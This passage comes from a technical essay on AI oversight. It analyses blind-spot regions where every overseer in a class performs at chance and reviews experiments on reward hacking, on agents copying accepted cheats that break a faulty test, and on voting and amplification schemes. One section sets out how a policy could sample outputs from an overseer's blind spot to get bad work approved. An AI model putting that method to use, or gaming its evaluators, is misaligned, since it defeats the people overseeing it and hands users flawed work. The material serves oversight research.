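where the average E is over the region. The sum inside is typically about √k in size. Near-ties do occur, but they are too rare to fill a region that makes up a fixed share of all outputs, so the average is at least some fixed fraction of √k. Dividing by k leaves something on the order of 1/√k, and at least one requirement does as well as the average. With 101 requirements, even on the half of all outputs that come closest to a tie, checking a single requirement gives an accuracy of about 51.7%.

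Set γ = 1/√k. For large k, everyone who checks k/2 requirements errs on more than 20% of outputs, but on every region of fixed density, someone who checks a single requirement has an edge on the order of γ. Going from k/2 checks to one reduces ability by a factor of about γ², since γ² = 1/k, just as in the known proofs. To extend the example to circuits, Blanc and colleagues replace each requirement with a separate function that needs a large circuit of its own. A counting argument shows that, for some choice of these functions, computing them together doesn't make the circuit much smaller, though it doesn't identify the functions.

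Kumar's extension, from October 2025, has a much shorter proof and covers a far wider range of edges. The proof uses a random function of the first k bits of the input. There are too few circuits of size s to match most such functions on 99% of inputs, but a small circuit can still gain an edge. It divides the 2ᵏ possible values of those bits into blocks of about 1/γ² and stores the more common answer for each block, which it gives for every input in that block. Among m random answers, the more common one typically leads by about √m, so the edge is about 1/√m, which is γ when m is 1/γ². The circuit stores only a fraction γ² of the full table. With some added pseudorandomness, the method works under any weighting of the inputs, so choosing a much smaller region doesn't help either. Kumar leaves open how the loss must depend on δ. For δ = 1% and an edge of 0.1, it isn't known whether the unavoidable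 factor is nearer to 100 or to 460, even ignoring constants.

Both proofs show that this loss occurs for some functions, but not that it occurs for all. There is no loss for the code reviewers, because the same class that errs on at least 1% of changes is also at chance on the interaction changes. The loss for a real reviewing task could lie anywhere between these extremes, and determining it would require knowledge of the task.

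### What kind of region the lemma gives

Complexity theorists call the region dense, meaning only that its share of the base distribution is a fixed multiple of δ. At δ = 0.01%, for example, the best possible share is 0.02%. About half of the outputs in the region are bad, since otherwise an overseer could beat chance there by approving everything or rejecting everything. If δ = 1%, about 200 of 10,000 cases fall in the region, and about 100 of those are bad outputs.

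The region need not have a description that a person would recognise. "Changes that affect both components" is an unusually simple description. In general, the proof gives each case a weight that depends on g(x), so calculating the weight requires knowing whether the output is good. In the earlier calculation with 100 outputs, the hard-core set was the ten bad outputs and ten of the good ones, which were picked at random and had nothing else in common.

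Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan partly describe the blind spot by giving different groups of cases separate hard-core sets. A rule built from a limited number of judges in the class sorts the cases into groups, whose number is on the order of 1/ε. In each large enough group, the hard-core set's share is twice that of the rarer answer, so it makes up 20% of a group where 90% of outputs are good. A developer who had this rule could learn which groups contain most of the blind spot, but not which outputs within a group belong to it. A person might also find the groups hard to interpret, since the rule defines them by the judges' verdicts and not by topic.

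The lemma covers only one base distribution at a time. If the policy starts submitting different outputs, both the region's share of the outputs and the mix of good and bad outputs inside it can change. For example, if the policy submitted only bad outputs from the region, an overseer who rejected everything in the region would always be right.

The basic lemma also assumes that each output is either good or bad. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan extend it to cases where g(x) is a probability, which could represent the share of experts who would approve the output. If experts split 60 to 40, even an ideal judge will disagree with a randomly chosen expert at least 40% of the time. The hard region can then contain disputed cases as well as difficult ones, and a stronger overseer would help only with the difficult ones.

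### Graded verdicts

Many overseers give a grade, say from 1 to 5, instead of a yes or no. Combining judges can fail to improve accuracy here too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models never beat the most accurate single judge. *Universal Hardness From Masking Channels* shows that the lemma does not carry over directly to more than two grades. With k > 2 possible grades, every judge can err on at least δ of cases without there being a region where all k grades look equally likely to every judge.

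The counterexample is a judge who can always name one wrong grade but has to guess among the rest. With five grades, this judge errs on three quarters of outputs. But there is no region where the grades look random to the judge, because the ruled-out grade would then be correct a fifth of the time, and it never is. The counterexample fails with two grades, because ruling out one identifies the other.

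The error rate does guarantee something weaker. If every combination of judges errs on at least δ of cases, there is a set of false grades that no judge in the class can tell from the true ones, up to the usual small ε. With k possible grades, the false grades differ from the true ones on at least kδ/(k − 1) of cases. For two grades this is 2δ, and reversing the true grades throughout the hard-core set produces such false grades. For five grades and δ = 1% it is 1.25%. Conversely, if no judge in the class can tell the true grades from false ones that differ on a share d of cases, it follows only that every judge errs on at least d/2 of cases.

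The paper also bounds how much noise is needed to make the grades look completely random to the class. If the error rate is δ, the noise can leave at least 4δ/k of the grades unchanged on average. With k = 5 possible grades and δ = 1%, this is 0.8%, which is worthless because replacing every grade with a random one would leave 20% unchanged by chance. The bound exceeds that baseline only when δ is above 25%.

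A developer who wants a region where judges are at chance can turn the grades back into yes-or-no questions by asking whether the output deserves at least a 2, at least a 3, and so on. If judges could answer each of the k − 1 questions for k grades with an error rate below δ/(k − 1), their combined answers would give the right grade on more than 1 − δ of cases. So if no combination of judges can grade that accurately, at least one question must have an error rate of δ/(k − 1) or more, and the original lemma gives a shared region of density 2δ/(k − 1) for that question. With five grades and δ = 1%, the region is 0.5% of cases. How much the region matters depends on the question. For example, if the developer accepts everything graded 3 or higher, it does no harm that the overseers can't tell a 4 from a 5.

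## Whether an optimizing policy could find the region

A region where every overseer in a class does no better than chance causes harm only if the policy submits outputs from it. A policy with enough information about the truth and its overseers could compute which cases are in the region. Without information about either, it might still come to produce such outputs, because training reinforces whatever the overseer approves. The lemma's formula is relevant to the first possibility, but almost all the experiments concern the second.

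### Computing the region from the truth

The weight of a case in the hard-core measure depends only on g(x), which records whether the output is good, and p(x), the best prediction that the class of overseers supports. Casacuberta and colleagues call this form "simple and explicit". A policy with access to both numbers can sample from the region by trial and error. It generates an output as usual, computes the weight μ(x), keeps the output with probability μ(x) and otherwise starts again. On average it keeps a fraction 2δ of its outputs, so it needs about 1/(2δ) tries for each one it keeps, which is 50 for δ = 1%. In the earlier example with 100 outputs, it would keep every bad output and about one in nine good outputs, which is about one in five overall. This procedure is an inference from the formula, and experimenters have not observed it.

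To know g(x), the policy has to judge outputs correctly in a region where every overseer in the class is guessing. A policy that judged outputs no better than the overseers do would be guessing there too. But an author often knows things about its own work that a reader would need a long time to find out. A policy that writes an interaction change has handled both components, so it knows whether their formats match, while the reviewer has time to read only one.

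To know p(x), the policy has to predict what overseers can and can't make out. It could in principle run the correction process on simulated judges, which takes up to 62,500 corrections for δ = 1% and ε = 0.1. A rough idea may be enough. In the code-review example, the policy only needs to know that reviewers read one component. But a bad estimate of p would not help. If the policy took p to be 1/2 everywhere, it would count every case as part of the region, and the overseers would catch its ordinary mistakes as usual.

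The figure of 50 tries is an average over the base distribution, which covers tasks as well as outputs. Users usually set the task, and the policy chooses only the output. The region might contain none of the policy's likely outputs for one task and most of them for another. An agent that chooses its own work has more freedom to find tasks where the region contains most of its likely outputs.

About half of the outputs the policy draws this way are good. To submit only bad outputs, it needs about 1/δ = 100 tries for each, and the lemma no longer protects it, because an overseer could then reject everything in the region. But the overseer must be able to recognise the region to do this without also rejecting good work elsewhere.

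### Why overseers usually cannot compute the weights

In the example with 100 outputs, p is 0.9 everywhere, each bad output has weight 1 and each good output has weight 1/9. An overseer in the class who could compute the weights could therefore classify every output in the region correctly, which contradicts the fact that nobody in the class does much better than chance there. The same contradiction arises wherever p(x) differs from 1/2, if the overseer also knows p(x), because good and bad outputs with the same prediction then have different weights.

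Recognising the region takes less than that. In the set version, the region is the 10 bad outputs plus 10 good ones picked at random. Suppose an overseer can tell these 20 from the other 80 but can't tell good from bad among them. A judge with this ability could reject the 20 and approve the 80. Its verdicts would have an average correlation of 0.16 with the gap between g and p, so the correction process could not have stopped at p = 0.9. It would have continued until p was close to 1 on the 80 and close to 1/2 on the 20. At p = 1/2, good and bad outputs both have weight 1, so the weight no longer distinguishes them.

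The code reviewers are in this position because they can see that a change affects both components, but not whether it is safe. The policy can use a visible mark like this to enter the region without knowing which cases are good. The overseer can also use it to set the marked cases aside, though this delays the good ones among them.

### Selecting on approval alone

Most policies learn from approval and never see the truth. In the simplest kind of selection, best-of-N, the policy writes N outputs for the same task and the system returns the one that the overseer rates highest. Suppose that false approvals make up 0.5% of the policy's outputs, as in the code-review example. The chance that N independent outputs include at least one is

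1 − 0.995^N,

which is 39% for N = 100 and 92% for N = 500.

The system may still return a good output. If the overseer answers only yes or no, the system has to pick at random among the approved outputs. It picks a bad one with probability f/(f + s), where f is the frequency of bad outputs that win approval and s is the frequency of good outputs that win approval.

| Good and approved (s) | False approvals (f) | Bad share of approved outputs | Chance that best-of-100 returns a false approval |
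|---|---|---|---|
| 49.5% | 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| 5% | 0.5% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 50% | 32% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 83% | 38% |

If false rejections also make up 0.5% of outputs, the overseer is right 99% of the time in every row. When good outputs are easy to produce, selecting for approval rarely leads to the blind spot. When only one output in a thousand is both good and approved, five in six approved outputs are bad. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one is approved, but doesn't change that proportion. A policy that learned to produce only approved outputs, without changing their relative proportions, would also produce bad outputs five times in six.

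This arithmetic does not require a hard-core set. Selection by one overseer favours that overseer's false approvals, wherever they are. If the reviewer approves interaction changes that leave A's format alone, the policy learns to leave A's format alone, and half of its interaction changes remain unsafe because B's format varies freely. The lemma's guarantee applies to the full set of interaction changes and does not extend to the approved half, where a reviewer who read B instead of A would judge every change correctly.

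### How far the policy has to move

The usual measure of how far training has moved a policy is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio between an output's new and old probabilities. If the new policy produces only outputs in a region of density d and keeps their relative probabilities unchanged, each of those outputs becomes 1/d times as likely, and the divergence is log(1/d). That is 3.9 for a region of density 2%, 5.3 for false approvals at 0.5%, and 13.8 for a flaw that affects one output in a million.

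These divergences are small for a language model. Over a 500-token response, a divergence of 5.3 is about 0.01 per token. Rarity is a good defence against blind search, but making a flaw a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 to the divergence a policy needs to concentrate on it. If a training method limits how far a policy may move, a limit loose enough for useful learning may therefore also let the policy reach the blind spot.

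A related measure averages the ratio instead of its logarithm. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) calls this average the coverage coefficient, C. For a policy that stays inside a region of density d, C is 1/d, so a 2% region gives C = 50. The paper applies C to a policy that produces the outputs we want, where a large C means that the original policy rarely produced them.

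They then ask how much true reward any method must lose, compared with that ideal policy, if its only guide is an imperfect evaluator. Let ε² be the evaluator's mean squared error on the original policy's outputs (this ε has nothing to do with the margin in the lemma). For any method, there is some task and evaluator for which the loss is at least

(1/4)·√(C·ε²).

With C = 50 and ε² = 0.01, this comes to 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. For yes-or-no verdicts, the squared error ε² equals the error rate δ, since each wrong verdict contributes 1. If the outputs we want make up a share 2δ of what the policy produces, C is 1/(2δ) and C·ε² is always 1/2. A more accurate overseer therefore doesn't improve this worst case if good outputs become rarer at the same rate.

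Suppose, for example, that 98% of a policy's outputs are bad and the overseer rejects them all. The other 2% are half good and half bad, and the overseer approves half of each, so its error rate is 1%. A policy that knew the truth would always produce good outputs, but anyone who relies on the verdicts gets a bad output half the time. The loss is therefore 1/2, above the minimum of 1/4 that the bound gives for C = 100.

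### Best-of-N when scores are graded

Best-of-N can make an output at most N times as likely. If the evaluator gives its highest scores to a group of bad outputs that the policy writes 1% of the time, best-of-N returns one of them 63% of the time at N = 100 and 99% of the time at N = 500. Huang and colleagues prove a bound on the loss that has two parts. One shrinks roughly as C/N, because more samples are more likely to include a good output. The other grows as √(N·ε²), because more samples also make it more likely that best-of-N selects an output the evaluator has scored too highly. For C = 50 and ε² = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the best balance is near N = 60. They also construct cases where the loss grows as √(N·ε²), so the second part is not just a weakness of the proof.

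They found the same pattern in an experiment on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. As N increased, the answers that a learned reward model preferred became more accurate at first and then less accurate, while their scores kept rising. With the yes-or-no overseer in the table, accuracy levels off instead of falling, because all approved outputs have the same score. Accuracy can fall only if the scores are graded and mistakes are concentrated among the highest-scoring outputs.

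*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues) proves that this rise and fall in true reward is inevitable for a broad class of selection methods that includes best-of-N. How soon the fall begins depends on the evaluator. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) found that a smoothed version of best-of-N, which does not always take the top-scoring output, is less affected by the fall, especially when the evaluator is poor.

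Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favourable verdict because they measure success by win rate, which comes from comparing outputs in pairs, instead of by average true reward. Under mild conditions on the policy and the evaluator, they prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N achieves the best possible win rate. Best-of-N can still reward hack, raising the score without improving quality, and they propose a variant that provably prevents this. The two results don't conflict, and which one matters depends on how much harm a bad output can do. A win rate counts a slightly worse output and a disastrous one as the same loss, so average reward seems the better measure for an overseer meant to prevent disasters.

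### Policies trained against fallible evaluators

Best-of-N leaves the policy unchanged. Training can do more, since each approved output makes similar outputs more likely in the next round. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether they could predict which flaw in a judge a policy would exploit. They first taught a 1.5-billion-parameter model to produce 14 known kinds of worthless answer at different low rates. They then trained it on mathematics problems, with a judge model's approval as the only reward. For each kind of worthless answer, they multiplied how often the policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. This product, which they call exposure, is the expected number of false approvals of that kind per training step.

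The 36 main experiments used seven judges, and a worthless kind of answer took hold in 12 of them. In all 12, the first kind to take hold had the highest exposure, but in only six did it also have the highest acceptance rate. So the flaw a policy finds first is often not the judge's worst. Average accuracy was an even worse guide to what the policy would exploit. Of two related judges, the policy exploited the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) in all three runs on hard problems, and the less accurate one in only one of three.

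Exposure is the frequency f from the table multiplied by the 256 outputs in each training step. No kind of answer with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within the 300 steps of a main run. False approvals at 0.5% would have an exposure of about 1.3, a little under that level. But the kinds of answer that took hold did so after earning between 234 and 804 rewards, so a longer run or a larger batch could make up the difference. This comparison assumes that the false approvals are all of one kind, which the lemma does not guarantee.

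Difficulty mattered as much as the table suggests. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy for the policy. In seven pairs a worthless kind of answer took hold on the hard problems only, and in none did it take hold on the easy ones. Their training method writes eight answers to each problem and rewards each according to how it compares with the group. If the judge accepts a share q of the group, each accepted answer receives a push of

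√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of the answers to hard problems and nearly two thirds of the answers to easy ones. An undeserved approval has a stronger effect on training when approvals are rarer, so the push was about 2.6 times as strong on hard problems.

Other experiments started without planted answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong grader to check each response against a list of criteria. The weak grader agreed with a panel of three frontier models on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones, while the strong grader agreed on 92% in both fields. Every 25 steps, the researchers measured the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. Under the weak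 grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

We would expect the rise under the weak grader if the policy were moving into a blind spot. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed much the same rise in medicine. The weak grader made about seven times as many such mistakes as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions. This is consistent with graders of different strength sharing a blind spot, although they could be making the same kinds of mistakes on different cases. The panel may also share some of the blind spot, in which case these counts are too low.

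*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used a model's answers to questions about its own work as the reward. Accuracy rose at first, then dropped sharply late in training while the reward kept increasing. Including correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. The policy was no stronger than its evaluator, so drift doesn't require a stronger policy, as computing the region would.

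*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave a grader one known bias at a time and recorded when the policy began to exploit it. It tested four biases in both healthcare and instruction following. According to Gupta and Joshi, the policy began to exploit six of the eight after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. It took longer to find biases that had less to do with the task.

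An evaluator can also make more errors on a stronger policy's outputs even if that policy wasn't trained against it. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that, without reference answers, rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's. An evaluator's error rate on one policy's outputs may therefore be far lower than its error rate on the successor's.

### Errors that training left alone

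Training does not always amplify an evaluator's mistakes. In Zhang's experiment with leaky code tests, false approvals raised the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but their share did not grow, even in a follow-up that ran to 800 steps. Untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs, so Zhang concluded that training was selecting existing mistakes rather than teaching the models to exploit the tests. In the largest group of false approvals, all 55 wrong programs were different, so a policy rewarded for one learns little that helps it produce another.

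*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) tested whether removing some of the reward for wrong patches would change the policy. It used stricter tests on 143 of 512 tasks, which caught a quarter of the false approvals in a sample. Agents trained on the stricter tests earned about 13 points less reward on those tasks, but the reward of agents trained on the old tests fell by almost as much when the stricter tests were applied to them. Most of the drop therefore came from stricter grading rather than from a change in behavior. Averaged over training, the agents trained on the stricter tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often than the other agents in two runs. The policy barely changed, and false approvals did not fade.

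These results may be a better guide to hard-core sets than the experiments with planted flaws, because a planted flaw has a simple description that a policy can learn from a few hundred rewards, and the lemma doesn't guarantee that a hard-core set has one. But both coding studies covered limited training, and a more capable policy might learn a pattern shared by the 55 programs that a small policy treats as unrelated.

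### Discoveries that pass between agents

When agents share their work, only one of them has to find a blind spot. If each of 256 agents submits one output and false approvals occur at a rate of 0.5%, the chance that at least one agent gets a false approval is 72%. The outcome then depends on whether the other agents copy the approved output.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test, which they could pass only by breaking a rule in their instructions. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that could see earlier submissions, 94% of the agents who saw a cheat the system had accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the cheating spread without further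 training.

Agents were much more likely to copy a cheat that had been accepted, but rejection didn't prevent copying. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat still cheated. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of agents whose first problem came with no record of earlier work). The rate was 39% when a fresh agent took over with only written notes, so most of the effect depended on the shared conversation.

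Vaid also built networks of 256 agents and placed one persistent cheater in each, without labelling any submission as accepted. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But on the second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. The tendency to copy cheats also varied between models. When it could see an accepted cheat, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat.

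The most important result for oversight is that one false approval can lead to many more. The rarity of blind spots then gives less protection, because agents no longer have to search for them separately. The experiments don't show that agents would spread an error that none of them recognised as one. In the experiments, the faulty test was visible to anyone who looked and the instructions forbade cheating, but an agent that copies a bad output from a hard-core set may believe the work is good.

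### What slows the search

A policy can learn to exploit a blind spot only if it sometimes produces answers that fall inside it. Before Lyu and colleagues planted the worthless answers, their policy hardly ever produced them. In one run against a judge known to be vulnerable, it wrote five in 76,800 attempts, and none led to the policy producing them regularly. Egashira and colleagues found that even a pattern that always won approval could fade if it was rare at the start and tended to accompany wrong answers, because the rewards for correct work pushed the policy away from it. Rare patterns that tended to accompany correct answers could spread. A blind spot close to good work is therefore easier to reach than one that requires the policy to do something unusual and wrong.

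The overseer's verdicts inside a hard-core set are also poor training feedback. If an overseer is right half the time on equal weights of good and bad outputs, it must approve both at the same rate. The signal strength J, which is the difference between those two approval rates, is then zero, and Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained on feedback with J = 0 do not learn. A policy therefore can't learn to produce better outputs inside the region, but it may still learn to enter it. If the overseer approves half of all outputs there, a policy that gets approval 10% of the time elsewhere has a strong incentive to enter, but one that gets it 90% of the time has none.

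A policy can learn which half of the region to aim for if the overseer always gives the same verdict on the same input. If each verdict inside the region were an independent coin toss, there would be no such half to find. Gupta and Joshi describe a planted flaw that produced a reward only half the time, and the policy did not exploit it.

Finally, a policy that learns only from approval gets no signal about which of its approved outputs are bad. Approval rewards good and bad outputs alike, so the policy has no reason to seek out false approvals, and it cannot use the formula for the weights. This protects against a policy that tries to get bad work approved, as long as it is no better at judging outputs than its overseers. It gives no protection where good approved outputs are rare, because a policy that produces whatever wins approval will mostly produce bad work there, even if it can't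 tell that the work is bad.

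## What repeating the same judgement can and cannot do

The simplest remedy for an unreliable overseer is to give it the same case n times, with fresh randomness each time, and take the majority verdict, where n is odd to avoid ties. Repetition can only make a difference if the overseer's verdicts vary. A language model that samples its words may give different verdicts on the same case, but a deterministic test suite always gives the same one.

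### How a majority vote changes accuracy on one case

Let q be the chance that a single verdict on a particular case is right, and suppose that the n verdicts on that case are independent. The share of right verdicts then has mean q and standard deviation √(q(1 − q)/n), so for large n it is almost certain to be close to q. As n grows, the majority therefore becomes almost certain to be right if q is above 1/2, and almost certain to be wrong if q is below 1/2. If q is exactly 1/2, the majority is equally likely to be right or wrong for every odd n.

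With three votes, the majority is right if all three verdicts are right, which has probability q³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3q²(1 − q). The total is 3q² − 2q³, and the change from a single verdict is

q(1 − q)(2q − 1).

This is positive when q is between 1/2 and 1, negative when q is between 0 and 1/2, and zero at 0, 1/2 and 1.

| Accuracy of one verdict (q) | 3 votes | 11 votes | 101 votes |
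|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99.97% | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The noisy overseer from the first example has q = 0.99 on every case, so taking the majority of three votes cuts its error rate from 1% to about 0.03%. The fixed overseer has q = 0 on 1% of cases and q = 1 on the rest, so its error rate stays at 1% however many times it votes. *Two Calls, Two Moments, and the Vote-Accuracy Curve of Repeated LLM Inference* (Liu, 2026) draws the same contrast between two populations of cases with equal average accuracy. As the number of votes grows, accuracy over a population tends to the share of cases with q above 1/2, plus half the share with q exactly 1/2.

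Majority voting can also weaken a policy's incentive to do good work. Suppose an overseer approves good outputs 99% of the time and a certain kind of bad output 60% of the time. The policy then gains 0.39 in expected approval by producing a good output instead of a bad one. With 101 votes, a majority approves the bad output 98% of the time, and the gain falls to about 0.02. If the reward were instead the share of votes that approve, the gain would stay at 0.39. These figures come from arithmetic, not from a training experiment.

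### Testing with two calls

A developer can estimate how many of an overseer's errors repeat by asking it twice about each of a set of cases with known answers. Liu proves that three votes are guaranteed to be more accurate than one exactly when fewer than half of the errors on the first call recur on the second. This is equivalent to cases with one right and one wrong verdict being more than twice as common as cases with two wrong verdicts.

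The noisy overseer passes this test easily, and the fixed overseer fails it. An overseer that tosses a coin each time in a 2% region and is always right elsewhere falls exactly on the boundary, because half of its errors recur, and voting does not improve its accuracy. When more than half of the errors recur, but not all, three votes might help or hurt, and two calls per case are not enough to tell which.

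The test assumes that repeated calls are independent once the case is fixed, which may not hold if a server reuses hidden state between calls. It also needs correct labels from a source other than the overseer. But it takes few resources to run, and single-call accuracy can't replace it. In Liu's experiments on two language benchmarks, one model was less accurate than another on a single call but more accurate after voting.

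### When the vote is itself a member of the class

On a hard-core set, every overseer in the class is at chance on average, but its accuracy can vary from case to case. Suppose an overseer is right 51% of the time on 98% of the cases in a region and always wrong on the other 2%. Its average accuracy is 50%, but a majority vote over unlimited repeated calls would be right on 98% of the cases. Liu's bounds show that two calls reveal little about how accurate such a vote would be. If average accuracy is 50% and the correlation between the two calls is 0.05, the accuracy of three votes is known to within 2.4 percentage points, while the accuracy of unlimited votes could lie anywhere in a range of 95 points.

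The lemma limits the vote's accuracy if the vote is small enough. Suppose the class contains every overseer who spends at most one minute on a case, and there is a region where none of them is right more than 1/2 + ε of the time. An overseer who needs five seconds per verdict can vote eleven times in 55 seconds and use the remaining five to count. Once we fix the random choices, each run is a fixed rule, and so is the vote. The vote takes no more than a minute, so it belongs to the class and is right at most 1/2 + ε of the time on the region. The same bound holds for every way of fixing the random choices, and therefore on average over them.

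The larger the class, the more voting this closure argument can rule out. Raising accuracy from 51% to 99% by voting takes about 13,500 votes, so to rule that out on the region, the class would have to include judges more than ten thousand times as large as the one voting.

A vote too large for the region's guarantee to cover may still have a minimum total error. In the earlier example, every reviewer with 100 minutes per change errs on at least 1% of changes, and the lemma gives a region where every reviewer with about one minute per change fails. A vote over 100 one-minute reviews takes 100 minutes, so it also errs on at least 1% of all changes. It may do well in that region, but then it must make enough mistakes elsewhere to keep its total error at or above 1%.

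Limits on information can be stricter than limits on time. A code reviewer who always reads component A can vote a million times without learning anything about component B. The combined vote still uses information from only one component, so its accuracy on the interaction changes stays at one half.

That changes if the reviewer picks a component at random for each verdict. Suppose they reject whenever that component's format has changed and otherwise approve 80% of the time.

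| Interaction change | Correct verdict | Accuracy of one verdict | Accuracy of a very large vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither format changed | approve | 80% | 100% |
| only A changed | reject | 60% | 100% |
| only B changed | reject | 60% | 100% |
| both formats changed | reject would be wrong | 0% | 0% |
| average | | 50% | 75% |

Each verdict uses at most one component, but the vote uses both, so the vote falls outside the class. The gain in this example came from reading different parts of the change, and rereading the same part would not have produced it. So when a developer reports that repetition helped on a hard region, it is worth asking what varied between the runs.

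### Christiano's three-agent scheme

Christiano's October 2016 proposal for reliability amplification uses repetition for tasks that require an action instead of a yes-or-no verdict. It samples three copies of an agent and lets them talk before each proposes an action. Each copy then approves as many of the proposals as it likes, and the scheme picks at random among those with the most approvals.

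Suppose each of the three copies is bad with probability ε, whatever the question. The probability that two or more are bad is about 3ε², or 0.03% for ε = 1%, and Christiano accepts that the scheme fails in that case. The probability that exactly one is bad is about 3ε, or 3%. If the scheme then picked a proposal at random, it would choose the bad one a third of the time, and the overall error would again be about ε. The benefit therefore depends entirely on whether the two sound copies can recognise each other, or at least recognise good proposals.

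We can put this in a formula. If a lone bad agent gets its proposal chosen with probability f, the total error is about

3εf + 3ε².

Perfect recognition means f = 0 and leaves an error of order ε². With f = 1/6, the scheme roughly halves the error, and repeating it on its own output halves the error again. Seven rounds would reduce an error rate of 1% to below 0.01%, but would require 3⁷ = 2,187 copies of the original agent. Christiano regarded ε² as the best case and expected the error generally to fall only by some constant factor. He also noted that agents who must criticise one another's proposals have less time to think about their own.

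Sometimes there is no way to recognise a good answer. Christiano imagined a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each agent picks among the 100 at random. If agents with good answers have no way to agree with each other, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the good ones, and no scheme can get the error below 1%. Yes-or-no verdicts avoid this problem because all correct verdicts on a given question are the same. The problem returns when an overseer has to write a criticism or choose a plan.

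Counting answers does harm when a bad answer is more common than any good one. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2026) proves that majority voting over a model's answers can then have a loss that does not shrink as the number of samples grows. If the best answer is rare enough, this holds even when each vote is weighted by a perfectly accurate score, because the bad answers' greater frequency outweighs their lower scores. The paper's alternative discards rare answers and then picks the highest-scoring one that remains. Its loss does not increase with more samples, but it does depend on the evaluator's errors, so the method can't repair an overseer's blind spot.

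A sequence of decisions is harder still. Three sound agents may each have a different long-term plan. If they take the first step of one agent's plan and that agent later fails, the others can be left unable to continue. Christiano's answer was that the agents would have to agree on a shared plan that any of them could continue.

He also assumed that the agents have roughly equal abilities. If each copy is a friendly human with probability 1 − ε and a malicious superintelligence with probability ε, two humans deliberating with a superintelligence will probably lose the argument. Even when the humans can block a terrible proposal, the superintelligence can tip the choice between their own two proposals towards the one more likely to fail. Repeated samples of one AI judge usually have similar abilities, so this concern applies more to a vote among different judges.

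### The objection about inputs where failure is likely

A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that the scheme assumes a small probability of failure on every input. On questions where the agent is very likely to fail, combining several copies makes failure more likely. By the three-vote formula for yes-or-no verdicts, an error probability of 60% on an input rises to 65%, and one of 90% rises to 97%.

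The commenter then answered the objection by noting that security amplification, Christiano's name for making bad inputs harder to find, is meant to handle such questions. On this reading, reliability amplification addresses a different danger, that a fault in an agent's motivation could, on any question, make it stop accepting correction. The commenter still found the assumption odd. If no input reliably causes the fault, it is unclear where a constant probability of failure would come from.

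On a hard-core set, every copy of the overseer fails on the same inputs, which is the problem security amplification addresses. Lowering the overseer's average error by voting might mislead a developer, because voting removes the scattered errors and leaves the ones a policy can trigger repeatedly.

### Judgements made of many smaller judgements

Overseers often handle a long task by splitting it into sub-questions. Suppose that there are k of these, drawn independently from the base distribution, and that a 2% region defeats the overseer. The chance that at least one sub-question falls in the region is

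1 − 0.98^k.

For k = 10 this is 18%, and for k = 50 it is 64%. The table also gives the chance of at least one wrong verdict when the overseer votes three times on every sub-question. The third column is for an overseer with a 1% chance of error on every sub-question before voting. The last column is for an overseer that errs only in the region, where it performs at chance and voting has no effect.

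| Sub-questions (k) | At least one in the region | A wrong verdict after voting, spread errors | A wrong verdict after voting, concentrated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 50 | 64% | 1.5% | 39% |
| 200 | 98% | 6% | 87% |

Without voting, both kinds of error would give the figures in the last column. Hardness amplification, as in the XOR lemma, is meant to produce this effect.

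The damage from a wrong sub-verdict depends on how the overseer combines the answers. If the final answer is whether an odd number of parts are faulty, any single mistake reverses it. If the overseer rejects an output when any part fails, one false rejection is enough to reject a good output, but a false approval matters only if the overseer rejects no other part.

Real sub-questions are also rarely independent. Fifty questions about one program may nearly all fall inside the region or nearly all outside it. The chance that at least one falls inside is then lower than 64%, but when that happens the overseer makes many mistakes at once. Splitting a task can also produce easier questions than those in the base distribution, and then the 2% figure no longer applies.

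AI judges already work this way when they check an output against a list of requirements, or rubric. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 such checks labelled by human annotators. The best judge of coding agents' work had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on met and unmet requirements) of 89.4%. If ten checks each had an independent 89.4% chance of being right, all ten would be right about a third of the time. Putting several requirements into one call can save money, but on the coding tasks every judge tested this way lost accuracy when a call contained four or five requirements, often by more than ten points.

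### Measurements of one AI judge asked repeatedly

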